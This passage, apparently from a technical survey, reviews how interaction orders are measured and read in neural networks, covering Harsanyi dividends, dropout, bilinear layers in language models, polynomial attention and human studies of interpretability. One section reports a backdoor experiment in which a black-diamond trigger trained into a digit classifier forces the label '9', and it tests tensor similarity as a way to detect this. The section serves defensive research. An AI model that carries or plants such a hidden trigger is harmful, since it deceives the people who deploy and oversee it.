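The weak interactions at middle context sizes may also come from the averaging. Deng and colleagues average each pair's interaction over all contexts of the same size before taking the absolute value. With ten features, a pair has one context of size zero, one of size eight, and 70 of size four. Suppose a model's outputs on all 1,024 subsets were independent random numbers. The average over 70 contexts would be about eight times smaller than the value for a single context, so this model would show the same U-shaped pattern. Yet if each feature were independently present with probability one half, a functional ANOVA would put about two-thirds of the model's variance at interaction orders four to six.

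Deng and colleagues use similar mathematics to explain the pattern as a difficulty in learning. They assume that the training signals from different contexts average to zero, so the signal at context size m shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts. The resulting curve fits their measurements only after they replace the number of features with a much smaller "effective" number.

Their training experiments give better evidence that context size matters. They added penalties that discourage interactions at chosen context sizes, then tested the networks on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. On census data, an eight-layer network trained to avoid large contexts was right 44.65% of the time, compared with 39.33% for a normal network and 2.02% for one trained to avoid small contexts. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, avoiding large contexts also reduced the gap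 between training and test loss from 0.580 to 0.384 in one network, though it fit the training images less well. The penalties did change the networks' behaviour, but these results don't show how many features any product contains.

Zhang and colleagues measured interactions in the same way but found that small contexts dominate, with no second peak at large ones. Some of their measurements were between units inside the network instead of between inputs, so the two results need not conflict.

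### Dropout as a brake on interactions

Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random fraction p of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each step. A product of k features survives only if all k of them do, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, use this to argue that dropout mainly suppresses high-order interactions. At p = 0.5, a single feature keeps 50% of its average effect, a product of three keeps 12.5% and a product of four keeps 6.25%. (They give 12.5% for the product of four, which contradicts their own formula.)

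For "I did not really like it", dropout with p = 0.5 shrinks each order's average contribution exactly as halving every feature did in the speech recogniser example, so the average score is again +0.4 instead of −0.3.

Lengerich and colleagues tested the idea on 1,500 examples of 25 random features with a random target, so any interaction a network found was spurious. More dropout reduced the total size of the learned effects and increased the share due to low-order effects. Neither stopping training early nor penalising large weights selectively reduced interactions.

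They also added k random features to a collection of newsgroup posts, along with a new category that was correct whenever all k features were above 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. The theory predicts this decline, but the new category also became rarer, covering half of the posts at k = 1 and an eighth at k = 3.

Zhang and colleagues likewise proved that dropout weakens Shapley interactions, assuming that most of the underlying dividends have the same sign. They also found stronger interactions on examples that a network had overfitted, and designed a penalty that reduces interactions directly. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) adds that dropping a fixed fraction of the inputs eliminates the largest contexts, because too few features remain to form them.

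The same arithmetic can measure interaction order in any network. If each feature of an input stays with probability t, the average output is a polynomial in t, and its tʲ coefficient is the sum of all dividends of order j. One could therefore run the network with features randomly removed at several values of t, then fit the polynomial to the average outputs. But this fit amplifies sampling noise. With 11 evenly spaced values of t, a typical error of 0.001 in each average becomes an error of about 1,200 in the order-ten contribution. A tensor train needs no random sampling, so its only errors come from rounding.

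### What a built-in list adds

Harsanyi dividends exist for every network, so interaction orders can be measured in any of them. A sum-of-products model differs in having one set of coefficients for all inputs. With a baseline of zero, the ReLU network for XOR, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), gives the pair a dividend of −2 when both features equal 1 and 0 when both equal 0.5, so measuring it at one input does not give its value at the other. In the sum of products x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the dividend of the pair is always −2x₁x₂, so the coefficient −2 applies to every input.

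Outside measurements can't replace a built-in limit on interaction order. To prove that an ordinary network has no interactions above order eight, even for one image, someone would have to test every subset of pixels, because a different output on a single untested subset would create interactions of the highest order.

Methods that measure interactions in large networks often avoid this problem by fitting a model with an explicit list of interactions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits decision trees to the network's outputs and computes the trees' interactions exactly. Only features on the same path through a tree can interact, so the depth of the trees limits the order. *PolySHAP* (2026) fits a polynomial, but with 60 or more features it can include only a few third-order terms. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) builds the list into the network itself. Its output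 is a weighted sum of units that each represent a Harsanyi interaction, so a single run gives both the prediction and the exact Shapley values.

Shapley indices cannot independently check a tensor train's decomposition, because they are calculated from the same terms when the baseline is the coding's zero point. The two would agree even if the terms were artefacts of blank pixels or random starting values. The indices are more useful for comparing different kinds of network. An image divided into 16 patches has only 65,536 subsets of patches, few enough to run all of them through both a tensor network and a convolutional network. Comparing the two with the same baseline would show whether the convolutional network's higher accuracy on digits and clothing comes with a different mix of interaction orders, counted in patches instead of pixels.

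## Polynomial layers in deep networks and language models

In the models discussed so far, the features were usually recognizable, such as pixels or words. A layer deep inside a network instead receives numbers that earlier layers have computed, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers represent. Researchers who build deep networks out of products therefore rarely count the inputs in each product, and look for the combinations of numbers that each layer multiplies.

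Their usual building block is the bilinear layer, which multiplies weighted sums of its input x in pairs and then mixes the results:

output = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Training sets the matrices W, V and P, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Many current language models use a similar layer called SwiGLU, which applies a smooth activation function to one of the two factors before the multiplication.

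### One matrix for each output

Row a of W and row a of V produce one product, (w_a·x)(v_a·x), which expands into the sum of w_ai v_aj x_i x_j over all i and j. The coefficients b_aij = w_ai v_aj form a three-index tensor. Summing its slices over a, weighted by one row of P, gives a matrix Q, and the corresponding output of the layer is xᵀQx. Because x_i x_j = x_j x_i, averaging Q with its transpose makes it symmetric without changing the output.

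Take W = [1 0; 0 1] and V = [2 4; 0 −1], and let P add the two products. The output is

x₁(2x₁ + 4x₂) − x₂² = 2x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂²

and the symmetric matrix is Q = [2 2; 2 −1]. An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. This Q has eigenvalue 3 in the direction [2 1] and eigenvalue −2 in the direction [1 −2]. After scaling both directions to length one, the same output becomes

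3·((2x₁ + x₂)/√5)² − 2·((x₁ − 2x₂)/√5)²

When both inputs equal 1, the two terms are 5.4 and −0.4, for a total of 5.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) introduced this way of reading a bilinear layer, and *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. It lets an analyst rank the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues and ignore those with small eigenvalues. In the example, the term with the larger eigenvalue gives 5.4 on its own, and the full output is 5. But the ranking does not depend on which inputs occur. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the term with the larger eigenvalue is zero, and the whole output of −10 comes from the other term.

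The example also shows that interaction order has no fixed meaning here, because it depends on which variables are used. The pair contributes 4 of the 5 when the function is written in terms of x₁ and x₂, but rewriting it in terms of the eigenvectors leaves only two squared features and no interaction. Completing the square gives another exact version, 2(x₁ + x₂)² − 3x₂². Requiring perpendicular directions selects the eigenvectors, but a network's meaningful features need not be perpendicular, a limitation that Pearce and colleagues acknowledge.

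### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on the same digit and clothing images as Convy and Whaley. Each class has its own matrix, and they drew its eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, two of the leading eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and two respond to the bottom segment. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

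The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Convy and Whaley found much less agreement between the order profiles of their networks, but those networks had far more freedom because they could multiply up to 64 pixels together.

Adding random noise to every pixel during training also helped. Without it, the eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. The noise makes these pixels vary, which penalises weights that rely on them. Pearce and colleagues confirmed that the weights on edge pixels mattered by using them to design a pattern that changes only those pixels and causes misclassifications.

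A public interpretability challenge also provided one test with a known answer. Its labels depended on whether an image resembled either a secret target (a particular handwritten 1) or the target's negative. A bilinear network trained on these labels had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector reproduced the target. The task suits the method unusually well because a squared similarity treats an image and its negative alike.

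### Bilinear layers in language models

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with layers that process each word's activations separately. Pearce and colleagues made the second kind of layer bilinear in three language models, with 33, 162 and 335 million parameters. To get meaningful inputs and outputs for these bilinear layers, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands.

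Their main example, which they describe as cherry-picked, comes from the smallest model. One output feature becomes active after words like "not" and makes positive words more likely when the context is negative. Its strongest interactions pair negation features with negative-sentiment features, and neither kind has much effect alone. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two inputs gives this pattern because, as in a kVNN, it is proportional to the square of their sum minus the square of their difference. The two squares cancel when only one input is present, and only the square of the sum remains when both are. In the model, the two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, so they explain less than half of its variance.

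Across all three models, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 when the output feature was active, and most features exceeded 0.75 with two eigenvectors. These correlations depend heavily on the autoencoder, however. Training an autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Autoencoders with similar reconstruction error can therefore differ widely in how simple they make the same layer look.

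Bilinear layers reduce accuracy only slightly. In a 30-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with a ReLU-based variant and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less training. With equal training time instead of equal data, the differences almost vanished. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually making its activation function linear during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the original function.

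### Why researchers read the layers and not the input orders

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked up to four bilinear layers to recognise house numbers in photographs. As in Volterra networks, each layer can double the degree, so three layers reach degree eight. An image of 1,024 greyscale pixels has about 3 × 10¹⁹ products of degree eight or less. The three layers' tensors have only about 50 million entries in total, and each entry is the weight on a product of two inputs to its layer.

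In the discussion below *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), a reader mentioned unpublished 2022 work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that apparently split ordinary networks into terms of different orders. Logan Riggs, who trains polynomial language models, says there that he expects the approach to fail on polynomial transformers as well, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

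Reading each layer separately can mislead because a layer may compute things that later layers ignore. Dooms and colleagues rank the directions inside each layer by their effect on the final output, using the weights of the whole network. In their three-layer network, analysing each matrix alone suggested that between 83 and 229 directions mattered at each stage. The whole-network method reduced this to between 2 and 13, and removing about 70% of the directions did not reduce accuracy.

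The first two layers were also nearly linear. Products with the constant 1, which each layer receives along with its input, made up about 90% of the size of their weights. If those layers were exactly linear, the network would contain no product of more than two pixels, despite its maximum degree of eight. This conclusion about input orders doesn't require listing them, but it is based on the size of the weights, so it would need checking on real images.

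These networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. The best had four layers and reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the four-layer ReLU network.

Nie (2025), in *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, took stacking much further to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each block multiplies two processed copies of its input and adds the result to the original:

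x + B((A₁x) ⊙ (A₂x))

The three versions have 34, 44 and 56 blocks and between 7.1 and 35.9 million parameters. With 34 blocks, the maximum degree is 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. An image has far fewer pixels, so the highest-degree terms must repeat the same pixels many times, and the degree is almost no guide to interaction order. Adding the original input preserves lower-degree terms at every block, contrary to Nie's statement that every term has the maximum degree.

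Nie reports that these networks outperform earlier polynomial networks on ImageNet and perform comparably to standard architectures on a range of tasks. ImageNet is a much harder test than 8×8 digit images. But Nie improved accuracy by adding layer normalization, which means the network is no longer a polynomial.

### How normalization and softmax break the polynomial

Layer normalization keeps deep networks stable by subtracting the mean of a layer's values and dividing by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the input, so the result is a ratio containing a square root. A simpler version, which divides the input by its length, shows how normalization changes the balance between interaction orders. In x₁ + x₁x₂ with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the single feature contributes 3 and the pair contributes 12. Dividing the inputs by their length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8, so the contributions become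 0.6 and 0.48. The pair's contribution falls from 4 times the single feature's to 0.8 times, a change that depends on the input's length.

Attention has a similar problem. It computes a score from a "query" for one word and a "key" for another, and softmax converts the scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The power series of an exponential has infinitely many terms, and no polynomial can reproduce the division either.

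One way around this, used by Dooms and colleagues, is to normalize by an average over many training examples. That average is fixed after training, so they multiply it into the neighbouring weight matrix and recover an exact polynomial.

For attention, Riggs replaces the softmax with the product of two separately trained sets of query–key scores. Each score has degree two, so their product has degree four, and multiplying by the values raises it to five. In language models with about 500 million parameters, this polynomial attention needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss as softmax, while replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer made practically no difference. Riggs estimates that the attention variant is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. It had about 10% more parameters, and smaller models did much worse with it. These models also normalize the queries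 and keys, so they are not fully polynomial either.

### Comparing whole networks

A network with an exact polynomial form allows comparisons that ordinary networks don't. The layers (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and x₁·x₁ − x₂·x₂ have different weights but compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, introduce tensor similarity, which recognises such cases from the weights alone. For networks f and g, it is

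E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[f(x)²] · E[g(x)²])

where E is the average over inputs drawn from independent standard normal distributions. If the networks have several outputs, the products are summed over them. The result is 1 only when one function is a positive multiple of the other. Nobody has to sample any inputs, because the averages of products of normal variables have known formulas. For deep networks, the calculation goes through the layers one at a time and never writes out the full tensor.

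They tested it with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. While training a house-number classifier, they added a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelled those images "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They scored each method of detecting the change by taking the average similarity between versions of the network from the same phase of training and subtracting the average similarity between versions from before the attack and versions from after it.

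| Comparison | Drop in similarity caused by the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, compared entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Looking at the trigger images works best, but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity identifies the right digit without that knowledge. However, it needs an earlier version of the network for comparison, so it could not flag a backdoor in a model that someone receives already trained. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied it to 101 snapshots of a two-layer attention model learning from text, where it showed distinct stages of training more clearly than other measures did.

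The choice of normally distributed inputs affects the result, just as the choice of data distribution does in functional ANOVA. The earlier function x₃ + 1000(x₃ + 2x₁x₃) equals x₃ on every image in which pixel 1 is blank, yet its tensor similarity to x₃ is only 0.45. Tensor similarity is meant to be this sensitive when used to find backdoors, but when used to explain what a model does with real images, it counts differences that never appear in them.

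### When a function determines its weights

Interpreting a network's weights makes most sense if no other weights compute the same function. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) study when this holds for networks that alternate weight matrices with powers, such as squaring every value. Reordering the hidden units, or rescaling one and compensating in the next layer, leaves the function unchanged, so they count weights that differ only in these ways as the same. An architecture is finitely identifiable if, for almost every choice of weights, only finitely many other choices give the same function.

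Their main theorem shows that a deep network design is finitely identifiable if every two consecutive layers are, when treated as a shallow network with no more inputs than the narrowest layer up to that point. This covers any network without constant terms whose layers never get wider, as long as each hidden layer has at least two units and the network has at least two outputs. With a single output, the last power must be at least 3, because a sum of squares can be rewritten in many equivalent forms, for example by completing the square. Layers that get wider need higher powers, and a power of 2d − 1 is always enough for a layer of d units.

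"Finitely many" can still mean more than one. Usevich and colleagues give two networks that both output (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². The first layer of one computes x₁² and x₂², while the first layer of the other computes (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². An analyst would describe the first network as handling the inputs separately and the second as comparing them. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such cases are rare exceptions, but have not proved it.

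Trained weights may be closer to the uniqueness theorems' exceptions than random weights are. A network with one unnecessary hidden unit has infinitely many equivalent versions, and Dooms and colleagues could remove most of the directions in their network. The theorems also don't cover bilinear layers with two different matrices, and they assume the function is known for every input, while training data cover only some inputs. Even unique weights would not determine how the output splits into interaction orders, which also depends on how the inputs are coded.

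### Exact contributions of words

Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026, *Reading Why*) built a transformer whose attention weights are squared query–key scores divided by their sum. This division makes the model a ratio of polynomials. To explain a prediction, they hold every divisor fixed at its value for the sentences in question. The result is a polynomial whose variables are the words' amplitudes, one number per word.

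The model is a polynomial whose degree can reach 200. A squared score has degree four, attention raises it to five, the feed-forward step doubles that to 10, a second block raises it to 100, and squaring at the output brings it to 200. Integrated gradients then gives each word's contribution by scaling all the words up from zero and adding up each word's effect along the way. For a polynomial of degree 200, evaluating 100 points on this path gives the exact answer, and the contributions added up to the prediction within 10⁻¹³.

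These contributions mix interaction orders, as Shapley values do, but they also depend on repeated factors. Integrated gradients assign two-thirds of x₁²x₂ to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns half. Repeated factors must be common here, because scaling all the amplitudes together changes the prediction roughly as the scale factor raised to a power between 30 and 45, while a typical pair of sentences has only 23 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

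The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified each answer, so Tongloy and colleagues could measure the share of a model's top-ranked words that annotators had also highlighted. Random rankings score 0.354. The researchers also trained a similar model without the constraints they had adopted because of their interest in optical and quantum hardware, then replaced its bilinear layer with one that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

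| Model | Accuracy | Deleting the top word changes the answer | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with squared scores | 77.5% | 44% | 0.52 |
| Unconstrained polynomial version | 79.0% | 45% | 0.53 |
| The same with GELU | 77.1% | 27% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary softmax transformer | 76.6% | 31% | 0.47 |
| No model, last token first | n/a | 6–8% | 0.59 |

With GELU, the contributions no longer add up exactly, and they are worse by both measures. The median discrepancy is only 0.4%, so numerical error probably isn't why they are worse. It seems more likely that integrated gradients describe this kind of polynomial better than they describe a network with GELU.

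The drop in agreement from 0.53 to 0.46 is weak evidence about explanations. Ranking the last token first matches the annotators' highlights better than any of the models do, because people tended to highlight words near the end. The deletion test is more convincing, but multiplying each word's amplitude by its gradient takes much less computation and did almost as well on the main model (43%). A model that ignores word order reached 77.8% accuracy, so the task may not require much interaction between words.

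### Products of learned features

One can add products to the tool that analyses a language model instead of to the model itself. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations by adding up one fixed direction per active feature. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds a direction for every pair and every triple of active features. For example, the features for "star" and "coffee" together add a direction related to Starbucks. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE computes each pair's direction from two short trained vectors, one per feature, much as a factorization machine does. In GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3% to the autoencoder's parameters.

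PolySAE was tested on four language models with three types of sparse autoencoder. Single features became better at identifying properties such as a text's language or topic, and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose by about 8 points on average. The gain was nearly 12 points on GPT-2 Small but only about 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. The reconstructions did not improve, and their error was slightly higher in seven of the 12 comparisons. One would expect the error to fall if activations contained many products that ordinary autoencoders miss.

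The strength of a pair's interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its features occurred together, so the terms do not simply reflect common combinations. To test whether the terms are meaningful, Koromilas and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score 70,000 pairs on how well they matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. The significance of that result depends on how often GPT-4o-mini would score random pairs that highly.

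They also steered GPT-2's text towards a combined concept by adding feature directions to its activations. This made the target word more likely in 230 of 324 cases, and PolySAE beat the ordinary autoencoder on 21 of 27 concepts. They used the two features' individual directions, not the direction for the pair, so the experiment suggests that training with products improves the single features but gives little evidence about the products themselves.

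*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes features that are quadratic functions of the activations, so they can capture curved shapes as well as directions. Different versions of the method learned entirely different dictionaries but found the same underlying subspaces, so the subspaces may be more trustworthy than the individual features.

### The largest models so far

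Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, count only a handful of works that analyse products inside language models, and say that commercial models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest experiments with polynomial parts use much smaller models. As the models in these experiments get larger, either a smaller share of the model is polynomial or less of it has been explained.

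| Source | Largest model | Polynomial part | Result at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koromilas and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, about 2 billion parameters | Only the autoencoder's decoder | Better single features |
| Pearce and colleagues | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Feed-forward layers | Small increase in loss |
| Riggs | About 500 million | Feed-forward layers and most of attention | Small increase in training data |
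| Pearce and colleagues | 335 million | Feed-forward layers | A few eigenvectors approximate many output features |
| Nie | 35.9 million | Whole network, if it has no layer normalization | Image classification |
| Tongloy and colleagues | 1.5 million | Whole network, with divisors held fixed | Exact sums of word contributions |

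## How many interaction terms a person can read

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) found that even people used to interpreting data struggle to understand an interaction between four variables, and do no better than guessing with five. They used bar charts, not neural networks, but their result is still a reason to doubt that an exact list of products makes a model understandable if many of the products contain four or more features.

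### The limit at four variables

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this kind of data. Each problem consisted of a bar chart of invented data on an everyday topic, such as preferences for fresh or frozen cakes, and an incomplete description of the chart. Participants chose the words that made the description correct. Every variable had two values, so a two-way interaction required four bars and a five-way interaction required 32. Halford and colleagues compared each three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which also had eight bars in total, to keep the amount of material from affecting the comparison.

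Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way problems, and they were also less confident. *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) quotes participants' comments on the four-way problems, such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford had already stated the four-variable limit by 1998 (University of Queensland, 1998), so the experiment supported an existing prediction.

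The three-word review model shows why each order is harder to read than the last. The word "not" changes the effect of adding "like" by −3.0 when "really" is absent and by −2.8 when it is present. The triple's coefficient, 0.2, is the difference between these two changes. To understand a four-way coefficient, a reader would have to work out two such differences and compare them.

Applying a term is much easier than understanding it in this way. With 0/1 features, the triple means "add 0.2 if all three words are present", and anyone could follow a similar rule for five words. With features of −1 and +1, even applying the rule is awkward, because a five-way product is positive when an even number of its features are −1.

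Familiarity may also raise the limit. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and egg together as a single step. The experiment used unfamiliar problems to prevent this kind of grouping, but a doctor reading a model of a familiar disease might group several features into one idea.

### Tests with pairs

Additive models usually stop at pairwise interactions, partly because a heat map can show a pair's whole effect. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) points out that higher-order interactions have no picture that is as easy to read.

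*Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) tested whether feature pairs help people predict what a model will do. Its model adds up powers of weighted sums, like a kVNN layer. The model classified birds into 200 species using 278 attributes, such as wing colour, that an image network had estimated from photographs. Adding pairs to a linear model increased accuracy from 74.5% to 77.9%, and adding triples gave 77.4%.

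Participants first saw eight photographs with explanations, four for each of two species. They then saw five explanations without photographs and guessed which of the two species the model had chosen. Each explanation listed the seven terms that contributed most. Each experiment had 150 participants, recruited online.

| Explanation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Polynomial with pairs | 71% |
| Linear model | 67% |
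| Ordinary network, explained by LIME | 65% |

LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour near one input. Random guessing would score 50%. The advantage over the linear model is small and only just significant (p = 0.038, one-sided test). The scores also exclude everyone who got the first answer wrong.

On average, 3.1 of the seven terms were pairs, so the polynomial's explanations could include about ten attributes instead of seven. To test whether the extra attributes explained the result, Dubey and colleagues varied the length of the explanations for the polynomial and for LIME. Seven terms worked best for both, and longer lists made people less accurate.

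This task doesn't require people to understand an interaction. Someone who noticed that a pair of attributes appeared with only one species could guess correctly without knowing why the pair mattered. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the best balance between accuracy and interpretability "appears to rest at pairwise interactions", but none of their participants saw a three-way interaction.

Participants in a smaller study had to work out the effect of changing a feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares two displays for models of hourly bicycle rentals. One has a separate curve for each condition, such as one for the effect of the hour on working days and another for days off. The other has a single main curve for the hour and heat maps for the hour paired with other features.

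The 25 participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with the conditional curves and 34% with the heat maps. The gap was widest, at 40% against 12%, when they were asked how much time would have to pass to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert scored 65% with the curves and 31% with the heat maps, and expertise did not help people read the heat maps. However, everyone used the conditional curves first, after a warm-up with curves from another model, so the comparison may favour the conditional curves.

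The two displays can represent the same function. Let w be 1 on working days and 0 on days off. The effect of the hour h is then

f(h) + w·g(h)

A list of terms shows f and g separately, so the reader has to add them to get the effect on a working day. The conditional display shows f and f + g, which saves one addition when there is only one pair. In the rental model with heat maps, however, the hour belonged to seven pairs, so its effect varied with the other features. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day usually lowered that model's prediction by between 257 and 430 rentals, while the drop in the conditional model was always 353.

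That simplicity makes the conditional model somewhat less accurate. With its default settings, its typical error was 62 rentals, compared with 55 for the model with heat maps and 100 for a model with one curve per feature.

Conditional curves can also show higher-order interactions. For example, a curve for the hour on working days in the second year of the data represents a three-feature interaction. But each added condition can double the number of curves, and according to the paper, a plot with eight curves, enough for four-feature interactions, is no longer readable at a glance.

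### Terms that have no meaning

In *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2022) object to polynomial models that include powers of a feature. In one they trained to predict medical insurance costs, the feature (smoker = yes) had a large positive contribution, but its square had a negative one. They argue that a reader cannot know what (smoker = yes)² means, or what effect smoking has.

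A squared term adds nothing for a yes/no feature such as smoking. If x is 0 or 1, then x² equals x, so 3x − x² and 2x are the same function. Only the total, 2, is informative about smoking, and no amount of data can determine how the model should divide it between the two terms. For a numerical feature such as age, a squared term lets the effect of one more year depend on the person's age. But a reader would still have to combine it with the linear term, and a single curve for age would be easier to understand.

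Kim and colleagues propose an alternative that does use curves. Each feature passes through its own small network, and the model multiplies only the outputs of different features. To leave out powers of a single output, it uses sums of squares, cubes and so on, as in the split of a kVNN layer by interaction order. The computation grows in proportion to the number of features. On ten datasets, removing the powers had almost no effect on accuracy, changing R² or AUC by at most 0.005.

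A feature and its pairs can still have opposite signs after powers are removed. In a credit dataset, a higher external risk estimate raised the prediction through its own curve. Its pair with the number of instalment loans with a balance lowered the prediction when there were few such loans, even if the risk estimate was high. Kim and colleagues present this as a detail that a model without interactions would miss. They may be right, but the model does not force the learned curves to average zero, so the pair may have absorbed part of the risk estimate's own effect.

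### Products instead of sums

Even when every term has a meaning, a sum can hide how a feature works. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, illustrate this with the function

x₁²x₂(1 + x₃)

The features are independent, with means of 0, −1 and −1. Since 1 + x₃ averages zero, the average output is zero at every value of x₁, so a plot of it against x₁ is flat even though x₁² multiplies everything else. Several kinds of model that Liu and Hiabu fitted to data from this function produced flat plots.

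Functional ANOVA doesn't lose the effect of x₁, but it does scatter it. With the variances Liu and Hiabu chose, the function splits into four components:

| Features | Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | −(1 + x₃) | 10% |
| x₁ and x₃ | −(x₁² − 1)(1 + x₃) | 21% |
| x₂ and x₃ | (x₂ + 1)(1 + x₃) | 23% |
| all three | (x₁² − 1)(x₂ + 1)(1 + x₃) | 46% |

A reader would have to recognise that these four components, spread over three orders, come from multiplying three simple factors. The earlier product of 20 factors is a more extreme case, with huge contributions that cancel each other.

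Liu and Hiabu's model, Tensor Separation Learning, keeps the factors together. It is a sum of stages, where each stage is one product minus another and each product multiplies one curve per feature. The curves are always positive, so each can only strengthen or weaken its product. If they could be negative, a high value on one curve might raise or lower the output, depending on the signs of the others. In the example, the first stage recovered the quadratic curve for x₁ that the averages had hidden.

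A single product could help readers get past the four-variable limit, because doubling one factor doubles the result whatever the other factors are, so a reader can consider one feature at a time. Subtracting a second product removes this advantage. If the two products are 10 and 9, the output is 1, and raising the first product by 10% doubles the output.

Cancellation can also return between stages. In a two-stage model of California house prices, the first stage had longitude peaks at Los Angeles and San Francisco and a latitude peak in the Bay Area. Multiplying these curves also produced high predicted prices at some inland desert locations, and the second stage had to subtract the excess. With eight features, two stages and two products per stage, a person has 32 curves to read.

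Liu and Hiabu think the main limitation of their method is that it lacks a unique solution. Suppose two features always have the same sign in the data. Doubling the first feature's curve and halving the second's wherever both features are negative doesn't change any predictions on the data. Repeated fits can therefore produce different curves, and a reader shouldn't treat any one of them as the true effect of a feature.

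Liu and Hiabu compared interpretable models on 27 datasets. Their method was the most accurate on five, and an older method that also adds up products of one-feature curves was the most accurate on 13. An additive model with pairwise interactions was the most accurate on another five, and Liu and Hiabu recommend it when interactions are weak. Products of curves can therefore predict well, but they did not test whether people understand products better than sums.

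### Checking a model and explaining a decision

A summary by order can show whether reading only the simple terms is enough. *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (2021) uses it this way, in a model with terms for single features and pairs, plus one term that covers all the higher orders. An interpretation based on the single-feature and pair terms is fairly trustworthy if the higher-order term is small, but misses much of what the model does if that term is large.

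In the review "I did not really like it", the terms up to pairs sum to −0.5 and the full score is −0.3, so someone who ignored the triple would still reach the right verdict. Checking how often the verdict stays the same over many inputs is safer than looking at the average size of the higher-order terms, because a small term can reverse a close decision. To understand why the review got a negative score, the reader still needs the −3.0 term for "like" with "not", which neither check provides.

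Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives an example of such an account for a passenger on the Titanic. The model has a constant and three terms, and a positive total predicts survival:

- Constant: −0.010
- Sex and class: 0.005
- Age and class: −2.012
- Sex and number of siblings or spouses aboard: 0.097

The total is −1.92. Almost all of it comes from the term for age and class, which counts heavily against adults in third class. A historian could check that claim. But the list doesn't separate the contributions by order, because each term combines the interaction between two features with their individual effects.

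Koike argues that the heat maps in most models with pairs are too irregular to check against expert knowledge, so each term in Koike's model is a single smooth hill or valley. Adding terms generally improves accuracy but gives the reader more to inspect. With 15 terms, the typical error in predicting bicycle rentals was 66, compared with 49 for a model with unrestricted pairs and 100 for one without pairs. Like Kim and colleagues, Koike relied on example plots and did not test the model on readers.

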